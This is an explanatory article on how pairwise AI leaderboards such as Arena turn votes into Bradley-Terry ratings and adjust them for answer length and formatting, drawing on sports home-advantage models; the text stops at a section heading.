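# Adjusting Pairwise AI Leaderboards for Style and Length

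## How votes between pairs of answers become a ranking

A pairwise leaderboard ranks AI models by collecting judgements on which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The best-known one, Arena, compares chatbots and other systems built on large language models, which are programs that write text in reply to a prompt. Members of the public judge the answers on Arena, while some other leaderboards use a language model as the judge. Both kinds of judge tend to favour longer answers and answers with more formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold text. Several leaderboards therefore publish rankings adjusted for style. The statistical model that turns votes into ratings is far older than chatbots, and these leaderboards add measurements of each answer's length and formatting to it, much as sports statisticians allow for home advantage.

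### A battle on Arena

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presented the project's first leaderboard, based on about a week of votes. The site later became LMArena and has been called Arena since January 2026.

A visitor types a prompt of any kind, and answers from two unnamed models appear side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It then draws new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Each such comparison that ends in a vote is called a battle. Visitors can also choose two models by name and compare them, but those votes don't count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

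The site has visitors compare answers because grading them is harder to standardise. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in a later paper also titled *Chatbot Arena*, point out that a large crowd of strangers will not share one marking scheme, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. In the version they describe, undecided visitors can keep chatting until they prefer one model, or press "tie" or "both are bad". By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

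Arena excludes some votes from the ranking. It thins out prompts that many people submit, which removed around 10% of votes when its *Leaderboard Changelog* described the step in July 2025. It also drops conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity. Since May 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through and counted those votes too. In these battles the visitor either picks an answer or skips, and Arena discards the skips, so in practice there are no ties.

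### From win rates to strengths

The obvious way to rank the models is by the share of battles each one wins. Take three models and some invented votes:

| Pair | Battles | Votes | Odds for the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 100 | 60 to 40 | 1.5 |
| B against C | 400 | 320 to 80 | 4 |
| A against C | 70 | 60 to 10 | 6 |

B has won 360 of its 500 battles, or 72%. A has won 120 of 170, or just under 71%. B ranks first by win rate, even though A beat B head to head and did better than B against C. B leads because four fifths of its battles were against the weakest model. A ranking therefore has to account for the strength of each model's opponents.

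If model A beats model B with probability p, A's odds of winning are p/(1 − p), so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 0.405. An even match has log-odds of zero, and swapping the two models only changes the sign.

Now suppose that odds multiply along a chain. If A's odds against B are 1.5 and B's odds against C are 4, then A's odds against C should be 1.5 × 4 = 6. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this rule to a 1955 paper by I. J. Good, and it is enough to fix the whole model. Logarithms turn the product into a sum: the log-odds of A over C equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. Choose C as a reference, and let a and b stand for the log-odds with which A and B beat it. Subtracting gives

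ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b

where p is the probability that A beats B. The same step works for any pair, so one number per model, its strength, settles every probability. This is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo devised it for chess tournaments in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found it again independently in 1952.

Fitting it is a case of logistic regression, the standard method for a yes-or-no outcome whose log-odds are a weighted sum of inputs. Every battle becomes a row of data with one column per model. The row has +1 for one contestant, −1 for the other and 0 for everyone else, and the outcome is 1 if the +1 model won:

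| Battle | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B, A wins | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| A against B, B wins | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B against C, B wins | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 |

The weights on the columns are the strengths. The software searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. These are the maximum-likelihood estimates. With them, each model's expected number of wins against the opponents it met equals the number it actually won. Hamilton and colleagues call this the retrodictive criterion.

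For the invented votes the answer needs no software, because I chose odds that multiply exactly.

With C's strength set to zero, B's is ln 4 = 1.386 and A's is ln 6 = 1.792, so A now ranks first. The gap between A and B is 0.405, the log-odds of their 60-to-40 result.

### The rating scale

Setting C to zero was an arbitrary choice. Every row of the data contains one +1 and one −1, so adding the same amount to all the strengths changes no predicted probability. Votes can therefore determine only the differences between strengths, not their overall level. Chiang and colleagues fix one model at zero. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes another common convention, which makes the strengths add up to zero.

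Leaderboards then stretch the numbers to look like chess ratings, on which 400 points mean tenfold odds of winning. Tenfold odds are log-odds of ln 10, or 2.303, so the multiplier is 400/ln 10, about 173.7:

rating = 1000 + 173.7 × strength

The three invented models get ratings of 1311, 1241 and 1000. With natural logarithms, the conversion multiplies each score by 173.7 and adds 1000, though one of Arena's technical posts loosely gives the factor as 400. The post is right that the rescaling is cosmetic. The 1000 is also arbitrary, so a model's ratings on two leaderboards are comparable only if the leaderboards share an anchor.

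In its first months, Arena used Elo, the rating system that chess federations use. Elo updates ratings after each game, so recent games count for more, which suits players who improve with practice. But most models on the leaderboard don't change after release, and Arena has the full record of battles, so in December 2023 it switched to fitting ratings to all the votes at once, regardless of their order.

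### When the votes disagree

The odds from real votes rarely multiply so exactly. Suppose the 70 battles between A and C had gone 50 to 20. A's odds against C would then be 2.5, far short of 6, and no three strengths could reproduce all three results. The maximum-likelihood fit puts A at 1248 and B at 1224, with C still at 1000. It predicts that A beats B 53.5% of the time, compared with 60% in the votes, and beats C 80.7% of the time, compared with 71.4%. A's expected wins are 53.5 against B and 56.5 against C, which add up to the 110 it won.

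In a compromise like this, the pair with the most battles has the most influence. If each of the three pairs had equal weight, the fit would give A 1212 and B 1183. Arena does something similar by weighting each battle in inverse proportion to how often battles of its kind appear. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, this keeps the scores unbiased however the site chooses its pairings. This is true if the scores are meant to estimate the strengths that fit best when pairings are spread evenly. Every weighting leads to the same strengths if the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as in the first table. Otherwise, the strengths depend on the weights, so choosing the weights is part of defining the ranking.

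If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of Bradley-Terry strengths can express that cycle, however the votes are weighted. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, each with its own win probability, and the Bradley-Terry model describes them all with 49 free numbers. Giving each model a single strength makes it possible to rank them all in one list.

### Why the battles must connect

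The fit can compare A and C without any direct battles between them, provided that both have been compared with B. But a chain of battles must link every model to every other. If one group of voters compared only A with B, and another compared only C with D, adding 5 to the strengths of both C and D would leave every prediction about the observed pairs unchanged. The votes therefore can't determine how A and B rank against C and D. Battles between a single additional model and members of both pairs would connect the two pairs, but the whole comparison between them would then depend on that model's battles.

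Even when a chain of battles connects all the models, their ratings may not be finite. If a model has won every battle, raising its strength always improves the fit to the votes, so the estimate grows without limit. In 1957, Lester Ford showed that the ratings are finite exactly when, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, each group contains a model that has beaten some model in the other. Fang and colleagues note that a small penalty on extreme strengths also keeps the estimates finite. An unbeaten model is unlikely to be a problem on Arena, because the site lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes.

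Having too few votes between some models causes more trouble in practice. In 2023 Arena rated the March version of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 1201 and the June version at 1152, a surprising lead for the older version. Arena had retired the March version in June, so that version had no battles against later models. Arena listed this as a possible cause of the gap, along with a change in its users and a real preference for the older version. It put the March version back online, and the model was still doing well after 1,000 new votes.

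### From ratings to ranks

The last step is to sort the ratings, taking chance into account. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduced the code behind the leaderboard, includes a sample ranking calculated from votes released in July 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first with 1124 points (95% confidence interval 1118 to 1131). An earlier preview of the same model ranks second with 1098 points and a wider interval (1082 to 1114).

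Arena now reports a range of ranks next to each model's place in the list. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Among the ten models in the sample, the preview could rank anywhere from second to sixth.

The ratings are also close together. First and tenth place are 63 points apart, which means the leader would beat the tenth model in about 59% of their battles. An influence on voters that shifts ratings by a few dozen points can reorder most of such a list.

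### Thurstone's noisy perceptions

The Bradley-Terry model doesn't describe how a voter forms a preference, but an older model does. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone describes a person comparing specimens of handwriting for excellence. Each look at a specimen sets off what Thurstone called a "discriminal process", whose result varies from one occasion to the next. Each specimen therefore has a distribution of perceived values, which Thurstone assumed to be normal (a bell curve). The person prefers the specimen with the higher perceived value on that occasion.

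The probability follows from the difference between the two perceived values. If the two values vary independently, their difference is also normal, with a mean equal to the gap between the two averages and a variance equal to the sum of the two variances. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another of Thurstone's papers from 1927, has an example in which specimen B's average is one unit above A's. A's perceived values have a standard deviation of 1 and B's of 1.5, so the difference has a standard deviation of √(1 + 2.25), or 1.80. The gap is then 0.555 standard deviations, and B wins 71% of the comparisons.

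When all items have the same spread, only the gap between their averages matters, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The two models differ in the curve that turns this gap into a probability. Thurstone's model uses the cumulative normal curve, or probit, and Bradley-Terry uses the logistic curve. Thurstone's approach also produces the logistic curve if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random values. Hamilton and colleagues recount a 1967 argument that a sensation leads to Thurstone's model if it is the average of many small stimuli, and to Bradley-Terry if it is the strongest of them.

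For most purposes the choice hardly matters. With the two curves scaled to have the same slope at an even match, the stronger model's chance of winning is:

| Rating gap | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| 200 points | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| 400 points | 90.9% | 92.5% |
| 800 points | 99.0% | 99.8% |

The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone curves diverge only in lopsided matches. With a gap of 800 points, the weaker model wins about one battle in 100 under Bradley-Terry and one in 500 under Thurstone. Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted statistical models are usually very similar.

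### Ties

Neither model, in its basic form, allows for ties. In 2023, Arena counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, so the 60-to-40 result between A and B could represent 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties. This rule is easy to apply, but it narrows the score gaps between AI models. In this example, it puts A 70 points ahead of B, while dropping the ties would put A 89 points ahead. It also treats 100 ties the same as 100 decisive votes that split evenly. Other statistical models give ties their own probability. In the Rao-Kupper model, one of several that Fang and colleagues list, a voter declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below some threshold, and the fit estimates the threshold along with the strengths.

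### What the vote responds to

In Thurstone's account, voters compare the perceived value of whole answers, so style can affect their choice. Arena instructs voters in *How It Works* to choose the answer that best fits their needs, and a voter who does so may respond to a correct fact, a clear explanation, a reassuring length or tidy headings. The vote does not record which of these mattered. The fit gives each model a single number for its strength, so anything a model does habitually that voters like raises that number.

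Suppose a developer enters the same model twice, and the second entry is instructed to use headings and bullet points, which changes only the layout of its answers. If voters prefer the formatted version in 55% of battles between the two, it will be rated 35 points higher, more than half the gap between first and tenth place in the July 2025 sample. Collecting more votes would make the estimate of this difference more precise, but it wouldn't show that the layout caused it.

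## Adding home advantage to the rating model

Sports statisticians face a simpler version of this problem. Teams win more often at home, so a team's record depends partly on where it played. In *Home-Field Advantage*, Swartz (2009) reports that home teams have won about 54% of games over the history of baseball, a figure that has barely changed in a century. Statisticians account for this by adding one term to the Bradley-Terry model, and style adjustment uses the same term. LMArena's published ranking code includes examples that rank basketball teams.

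### The extra term

Write a and b for the strengths of A and B, as before. The extended model is

log-odds that A beats B = a − b + c × x

The contrast x describes the circumstances of one contest. For home advantage, it is +1 if A is at home, −1 if B is at home and 0 on neutral ground. The coefficient c is the same for every contest, and the fit estimates it together with the strengths. If c is 0.3, playing at home adds 0.3 to a team's log-odds of winning and playing away subtracts 0.3.

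The contrast x has to change sign when A and B swap places because whatever helps one side hurts the other (Yan, 2025, *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*). If x were +1 whichever team came first in the formula, two equal teams would each have a 57% chance of beating the other, which is impossible. The simplest way to guarantee the change of sign is to measure something about each side and subtract. Scoring the home team 1 and the visitors 0 gives a difference of +1 or −1. The same subtraction works for each team's days of rest or the lengths of two answers. Anything the two sides share, such as the weather or the prompt, cancels out.

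In the data, the contrast is one more column. Both of these rows describe the same game, first from A's side and then from B's:

| Game | A | B | C | Home | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at home to B, A wins | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| B away to A, B loses | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Only one of them goes into the fit, and it doesn't matter which. Maximum likelihood treats the new column like the others. Butler and Whelan (2000) point out in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that the fit now reproduces the total number of home wins as well as each team's wins. Each additional covariate needs its own column and coefficient.

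A covariate can also help explain why some competitors are stronger than others. BradleyTerry2's *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to a package for the programming language R, uses body length this way in an analysis of fights between Augrabies flat lizards. Because a lizard's body length stays the same from one fight to the next, no number of fights could separate its effect from the lizard's strength. An adjustment needs a feature that varies between contests involving the same competitor, as the venue does.

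### Seven baseball teams

The standard example comes from Alan Agresti's textbook *Categorical Data Analysis* and covers the seven teams in the American League's Eastern Division in 1987. Each pair met 13 times, and the home team won 154 of the 273 games, or 56.4%. The win-loss records below come from the full results in *Results from repeated games among seven baseball teams, following Agresti*, a help page for the R package hyper2. The strengths are BradleyTerry2's estimates, with Baltimore's set to zero as the reference.

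| Team | Home record | Away record | Strength, ignoring venue | Strength, with home advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee | 28–11 | 22–17 | 1.58 | 1.62 |
| Detroit | 27–12 | 20–19 | 1.44 | 1.48 |
| Toronto | 22–17 | 22–17 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| New York | 24–15 | 19–20 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Boston | 25–13 | 15–25 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Cleveland | 18–21 | 13–26 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Baltimore | 10–30 | 8–30 | 0 | 0 |

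The home coefficient is 0.302, with a standard error of 0.131. Playing at home therefore multiplies a team's odds of winning by e^0.302, or 1.35. Between evenly matched teams, the home side wins with probability 1.35/2.35, or 57.5%. The advantage is worth about 53 points on the rating scale. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only one season of seven teams. The 95% confidence interval for the home side's win probability runs from about 51% to 64%, which includes Swartz's historical average.

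The estimate is a little higher than the 56.4% of games that home teams won, because many games were between unequal teams and a fixed shift in log-odds changes a probability most when it starts near 50%.

The home team's log-odds of winning are its strength minus the visitor's, plus the home-advantage coefficient. Milwaukee is 0.144 stronger than Detroit, so at home its log-odds are 0.144 + 0.302 = 0.446, a 61% chance of winning. In Detroit they are 0.144 − 0.302 = −0.158, a 46% chance, which makes Milwaukee the underdog there even though it is the stronger team.

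Adding home advantage makes the model fit the season better. Without it, the model predicts about 136 home wins, 18 fewer than there were. But the order of the seven teams stays the same, and no gap between two teams changes by more than 7 rating points. Every team played between 38 and 40 of its 78 games at home, so none gained much from the schedule.

### An uneven schedule

Ignoring the venue does more harm when some teams play at home more than others. Take three teams and some invented results. Suppose that playing at home doubles a team's odds and playing away halves them, which is a much larger effect than in baseball. A and B each play C 36 times and never meet each other:

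| Venue | Games | Results | Odds against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at home to C | 8 | 6 to 2 | 3 |
| A away to C | 28 | 12 to 16 | 0.75 |
| B at home to C | 24 | 16 to 8 | 2 |
| B away to C | 12 | 4 to 8 | 0.5 |

A has won 18 games and B has won 20, but A played 28 of its 36 games away, while B played only 12 away. A model without a home column doesn't account for this difference. It ranks B first, giving B odds of 1.25 to 1 against C and A even odds.

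The table contains enough information to undo this. If h is the home multiplier, A's odds at home are its odds on neutral ground times h, and its odds away are its neutral odds divided by h. Dividing the home odds by the away odds gives h² = 3/0.75 = 4, so h is 2 and A's neutral odds are 1.5. The same steps for B also give an h of 2, with neutral odds of 1. With C at 1000, adding a home column to the model changes A's rating from 1000 to 1070 and B's from 1039 to 1000.

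With an even schedule, A would have ranked first even without an adjustment for venue. If A had met C 28 times at each venue, the same odds would have given it 33 wins and 23 losses, while B would have won half its games. A model that ignored the venue would then give A a lead of 63 points instead of 70. Combining better chances at home with worse ones away pulls the overall record towards an even split, which brings the ratings slightly closer together. This is also the main reason all the strengths in the baseball table grew by 2 or 3% once the fit included home advantage.

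Yan simulated the opposite extreme, in which every pair of competitors met once and the lower-numbered one always had the advantage. The first competitor therefore had it in every contest and the last had it in none. When the fit ignored the advantage, the largest error in any competitor's estimated strength grew rapidly with the size of the advantage. Adding more competitors, and so more contests, didn't reduce this error. When the fit included the advantage as a covariate, the error stayed nearly the same however large the advantage was.

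### Order effects and the first move

The same term handles contests that have no home ground. In a taste test, people may prefer a sample because they tried it first. In 1977 Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver extended the Bradley-Terry model to cover such order effects. Butler and Whelan write the effect as a factor γ, the same for every item, that multiplies the odds of the item that comes first. The coefficient c is the logarithm of this factor, c = ln γ.

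In chess, White has the advantage of moving first. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, estimated this advantage from 24,888 games played at the US Chess Open between 2006 and 2019. When two players of average strength play and the game isn't drawn, White's odds of winning are 1.2 to 1, or a 54.5% chance.

Published coefficients can be compared only when they are in the same form. Glickman reports the coefficient behind these odds as 0.363, and the baseball coefficient is 0.302. But Glickman's formula multiplies the coefficient by half the contrast, so 0.363 is the whole difference between playing White and playing Black. In the form used here, where the contrast is +1 or −1, his coefficient is 0.18, or about 32 rating points, compared with 53 for baseball.

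Glickman also lets White's advantage depend on how good the two players are, by making the coefficient a constant plus a second number times the players' average strength. For two players about 350 rating points above average, White's share of decisive games rises from 54.5% to 55.4%. The evidence for any increase is weak, since the 95% interval for the second number starts at zero. An earlier set of 11,802 decisive games between masters, which Glickman analysed without a formal rating model, shows at most a slight rise among the strongest players. A single coefficient is a good approximation for chess but may not be for style, because voters might care more about layout when both answers are correct than when one is plainly wrong.

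### When home advantage differs by team

Another complication in the baseball table is that teams rank differently at home and away. Toronto had the same record both at home and away, with 22 wins and 17 losses in each. Boston won 25 and lost 13 at home but won 15 and lost 25 away. Boston had the third-best home record of the seven teams, and Toronto had the fifth-best. Toronto tied with Milwaukee for the best away record, while Boston was fifth.

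With about 39 games in each record, luck could easily produce differences of this size, and a model with one shared home advantage fits the season adequately. Butler and Whelan observe that a single coefficient is often consistent with the data, although sometimes only because there is too little data to show otherwise. When there is enough data, they treat each team as two competitors, one at home and one away, each with its own strength. Every game then matches one team's home strength against the other's away strength.

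If all teams share one home-advantage coefficient, playing at home adds the same amount to every team's strength, so the teams rank in the same order at home and away. If each team has its own home advantage, no single order may hold in both places. Suppose one team has a strength of 1.2 at home and 0.2 away, while another has 0.8 and 0.5. The first is better at home, the second is better away, and the first is slightly better on average. Data from more games would make the four estimates more precise, but the ranking would still depend on which comparison we chose to use.

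Averaging a team's home and away strengths is a natural compromise because the average describes a game on neutral ground. BradleyTerry2's guide describes the strengths in the simpler model similarly, as ability in the absence of any advantage. But none of the 273 baseball games took place on neutral ground, so the strengths refer to a contrast of zero, while every contrast in the data was +1 or −1. Much the same happens when a leaderboard rates chatbots as if their answers had equal length and formatting. If headings improve one model's answers more than another's, the order will also depend on the style the leaderboard uses for the comparison.

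### Covariates in Thurstone's model

In Thurstone's model, a covariate moves the average around which an item's perceived value varies. The probability becomes

P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b + c × x) / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two perceived values. Software commonly sets s to 1, because doubling the strengths, c and s together would leave every probability unchanged.

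This probit model has smaller coefficients than a logistic model fitted to the same data. At an even match, the logistic curve has a slope of 0.25 and the normal curve a slope of 0.40, so multiplying a probit coefficient by 1.6 gives roughly the logistic one. A factor of 1.7 matches the curves better over their whole range. Agresti's home coefficient of 0.302 corresponds to about 0.19 in a probit model, and both give the home side a 57.5% chance of beating an equal team.

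An example in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) can also be used to check strengths. In a survey, 303 students in Vienna compared six universities, two at a time, by where they would prefer to spend a semester abroad. The probit fit puts London 0.421 ahead of Paris, which gives London 66% of the preferences. Multiplying by 1.6 gives log-odds of 0.674, which the logistic curve also converts to 66%.

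The conversion factor depends on the choice of s. Some versions of Thurstone's model give each item's perceived value a standard deviation of 1. If the values vary independently, s is then √2 and the factor is about 1.13. Anyone comparing a probit style coefficient with a logistic one needs to know which s the probit model used.

### Correlated perceived values

The perceived values of two items may also rise and fall together. Two versions of the same chatbot, for instance, are likely to do well on the same prompts and badly on the same prompts. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, allow for this in models of votes from Chatbot Arena. The variance of the difference is then

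s² = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance measures how much the two values move together. The more they do, the smaller s becomes, because whatever affects both cancels out when we compare them.

Suppose A's average is half a unit above B's and each value has a standard deviation of 1. If the two vary independently, A wins 64% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 it wins 69%, and with 0.9 it wins 87%. So a model that is slightly but consistently better than a similar one can beat it most of the time, even though both do about equally well against everyone else, a pattern that a single strength per model can't reproduce.

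Correlation also changes the effect of a covariate. The formula divides c × x by s, which shrinks as the correlation between the two items' values rises, so the same advantage has a larger effect when the values are more correlated. An advantage of 0.2 gives an item a 56% chance of beating an equally rated item if their values vary independently, and a 67% chance if their correlation is 0.9. A model with a single coefficient and the same s for every pair averages over these differences.

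The covariances themselves can't be determined from votes. They affect votes only through the variances of the differences between items, and many sets of covariances give the same variances. For example, each difference has a variance of 2 if every item has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated, and also if every item has a variance of 2 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Ameli and colleagues therefore interpret measures of how dissimilar two chatbots are, which the data do determine, and use them to group the chatbots. They also have to limit the number of covariances, because fifty models would have 1,275 separate variances and covariances, compared with 49 free strengths. Their method does this by building the full set from a smaller number of underlying factors.

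Cattelan discusses a related kind of dependence, between comparisons made by the same person. Each student in the Vienna survey judged up to 15 pairs, and someone who wanted to go to London would have favoured London in all five comparisons that included it. A voter who dislikes long answers will likewise vote against them in many battles. A thousand votes from 20 people therefore give less information about the public's taste for length than a thousand votes from a thousand people, and a fit that treats every vote as independent will overstate the precision of the estimated coefficient.

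### Two corrections on Arena

In May 2026, Arena added two covariates of this kind, neither of which measures style. They apply to battles that begin partway through an ordinary chat with one model. Arena found that votes in these battles favoured the answer on the left and also favoured models from the same organisation as the model in the earlier chat. The Bradley-Terry fits for the text, vision, search and document leaderboards now include a column for each bias, is_direct_battle and same_org_indicator, and estimate both coefficients along with the model strengths.

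The first column represents a home advantage for the left-hand side. Arena codes the left-hand model as +1 in each battle, so a column with 1 for every mid-chat battle and 0 for all others adds a fixed amount to that model's log-odds only in those battles. To follow the sign rule, the second column must be +1 when only the left-hand model shares the organisation, −1 when only the right-hand one does, and 0 when both or neither do.

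The two biases affect the ranking to different degrees. Suppose the left-hand answer would win 52% of battles between equal models, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.08, or 14 rating points. If the site places models at random, a given model might by chance appear on the left in 51% of its battles. Without any correction, it would gain about 0.3 points. Random placement therefore removes nearly all of the left-hand advantage from the ranking, much as a baseball schedule with equal numbers of home and away games offsets home advantage.

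Random selection can't balance home advantage across organisations. Arena draws the two models in a mid-chat battle at random, but the earlier turns come from whichever model the visitor was already using. An organisation whose models attract many ordinary chats will therefore have the advantage more often. If one developer's models wrote the earlier turns in 30% of these battles and another's in 2%, an advantage of 14 points would favour the first developer's models by about 4 points on average. The extra column in the rating model adjusts for this imbalance.

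The organisation's coefficient is harder to interpret than the one for the left-hand side of the screen, because some of it may reflect a real preference. A model may simply continue a conversation more smoothly when a closely related model wrote the beginning. But visitors who were using one company's model may also have picked it because that company's models suit them.

### What a schedule assigns and a model produces

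League officials fix most venues before the season begins, and the venue doesn't depend on how well a team plays on the day. Many leagues' playoff rules give stronger teams more home games, but this doesn't bias the estimate of home advantage, because the model already accounts for team strength. So it is reasonable to read the home coefficient as the effect of the venue, and to expect that moving a game from Milwaukee to Detroit would change Milwaukee's chances by about as much as the model predicts.

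A chatbot produces the style and content of its answer together. Its answer may be longer than its opponent's because it repeats itself or because it includes a step that the opponent missed, and the difference in length can be the same in both cases. If voters reward the extra step, the length coefficient will include some of that reward. Random draws decide which models meet and which side each one appears on, but not how long their answers are.

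Adjusting for a covariate that is closely tied to quality can distort a ranking. Bookmakers' odds, which Yan mentions as a possible addition to a sports model, are an example. They would certainly improve the model's predictions, but bookmakers set them largely by judging how good the teams are. The coefficient on the odds would therefore account for much of the difference in quality that the team strengths had measured, and the team at the top of the adjusted ranking might be the one that bookmakers had most underrated.

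Style is partly like the venue of a match, which is separate from a team's ability, and partly like the betting odds, which reflect it. Arena treats length and formatting as confounders, or outside influences that distort the apparent link between a model's ability and its wins, but acknowledges that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. For example, putting a recipe into numbered steps instead of a single paragraph adds formatting, but also makes the recipe easier to follow.

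## Deciding what the adjusted ranking should measure

A voter who prefers a recipe in numbered steps may be choosing the more useful answer. Whether a leaderboard should remove that preference from its ratings depends on what its readers want to know. Some want to know which model people like best, others want to know which model people would like best if style were equal, and others want to know which model is most capable. Two models can rank in a different order depending on which of these the leaderboard measures.

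### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a visitor asks how to get limescale out of a kettle. Model A replies in one sentence: half-fill the kettle with equal parts of vinegar and water, boil it, leave it for an hour, empty it, then boil fresh water and throw that away. Model B opens by saying that limescale is a very common problem, then gives four numbered steps under a bold heading and adds a tip that citric acid works too. But its steps leave out the final boil with fresh water, so the next cup of tea will taste of vinegar.

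The pair resembles an example in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the August 2024 post that introduced style adjustment on Arena. One model in the example is accurate but terse, and the other is weaker on substance but writes long, well-formatted answers. LMSYS, the research group that ran Arena at the time, concluded that there is no single answer to which is better.

### Which model do people prefer as it comes?

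The raw ranking estimates how often a randomly chosen voter would pick model A over model B on a randomly chosen visitor prompt, seeing exactly what the two models wrote. In the kettle example, suppose 40 voters in 100 would pick A, because B's answer is easier to follow at the sink and few people notice the missing step.

A product team needs this comparison if it will show customers a model's answers unchanged. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) treats style as a feature of the product, like the handling of a car. It uses Arena votes to estimate how much more value people got from chatbots in July 2025 than a year earlier. For practical guidance, which would include the kettle example, tone, readability and formatting accounted for 44 to 47% of the gain. For coding, more intelligent models accounted for 71%. These shares depend on separating style from content in ordinary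 votes, which is hard, but they suggest that a team building a household assistant would lose a good deal by ignoring style.

### Which would they prefer in the same style?

Now imagine that an editor gives both answers the same number of words, headings, list items and bold phrases before voters see them, and changes nothing else. With both answers set out as numbered steps, A's extra step is easier to spot, so suppose 55 voters in 100 would now pick A.

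Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, interpret a lead in their adjusted ratings as a measure of how often a model should win when the answers do not differ in style. They had AI agents train chatbots from one of NVIDIA's base models and asked people to compare the results with NVIDIA's own finished version. NVIDIA's version led the best agent-trained model by 1182 to 1161 in the raw ranking. After adjustment, the two were nearly level, at 1094 and 1095.

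This comparison suits a developer who will reformat the model's output, for instance to fit a company's help pages. The developer may also be able to add formatting that a model leaves out. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, that did not consistently use Markdown, the markup that chat sites display as headings and bold text. Scale AI showed voters the plain output, and both models ranked low. Adjusting for Markdown alone raised o3 from ninth place to fifth. Also adjusting for length and loading time returned it to ninth.

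Choosing which features to adjust for is therefore part of deciding what the ranking should measure. Chen, Chiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended Arena's adjustment to how positive an answer sounds, but acknowledged that positive answers might also be better ones. Length raises a further difficulty because "the same answer, but shorter" can mean different things depending on which words are cut. To bring B's answer closer to A's length, the editor could cut the opening remark, which loses nothing, or the tip about citric acid, which loses something useful.

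### Which has the better content?

The ranking could instead measure how often an expert who has time to check every claim and ignores layout would judge the content of A's answer to be better. In the kettle example, the expert would probably choose A, because a complete method matters more than an alternative to vinegar. Researchers who track what models know and can work out need this measure.

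Votes can't measure whether answers are correct, even when the answers share a style. Equal formatting removes one influence on voters, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to check an answer. A voter who has never descaled a kettle may not notice that the instructions leave out a step, whatever their layout. A researcher who wants to measure correctness also needs expert graders or tests with known answers. Yet the people who run leaderboards often describe adjusted ratings as if they measured content. LMSYS expected them to reflect a model's "intrinsic ability" more closely, and Scale AI wants to measure preferences over "core model capabilities".

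### How style and votes come to be linked

Three mechanisms can make formatted answers win more often, and B's answer contains an example of each. An arrow in these diagrams means "influences".

| Role of style | Diagram | In B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| It sways voters without helping them | model → style → vote | The bold heading makes the answer look thorough |
| It is useful in itself | model → style → usefulness → vote | Numbered steps help the reader keep their place |
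| It accompanies good content | style ← content → vote | The citric acid tip makes the answer longer |

In the last row, voters might prefer the longer answer because it contains the tip, not because of its length. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can both lengthen an answer and improve it.

Some evidence suggests that style is useful and that it accompanies content. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 votes from clinicians, who explained 153 of them. About a third of the explanations mentioned depth and detail, about a fifth mentioned accuracy, and others mentioned clear presentation. But few people would admit to choosing an answer because it looked impressive, so these explanations can't show how often formatting sways voters without helping them. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 103 studies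 of learning, in which cues such as headings and emphasis helped people remember more, on average. Those people were studying a lesson, though, not choosing between two answers.

One chatbot in Huang and colleagues' experiment shows how length and content can change together. The agent that trained it, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, received the votes on its first version and then had three days to improve it. The chatbot's median answer grew from 61 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 508, and its adjusted rating went from 207 points below that of NVIDIA's version to 35 points below. Longer answers alone would not have narrowed the gap if length had only swayed voters and the adjustment had removed exactly that effect. Either the new answers contained more of what people wanted, or the adjustment understated how much people dislike very short ones.

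A fit with one coefficient for length combines all three mechanisms. It estimates how much more often longer answers win, whatever the reason.

### Confounder or mediator

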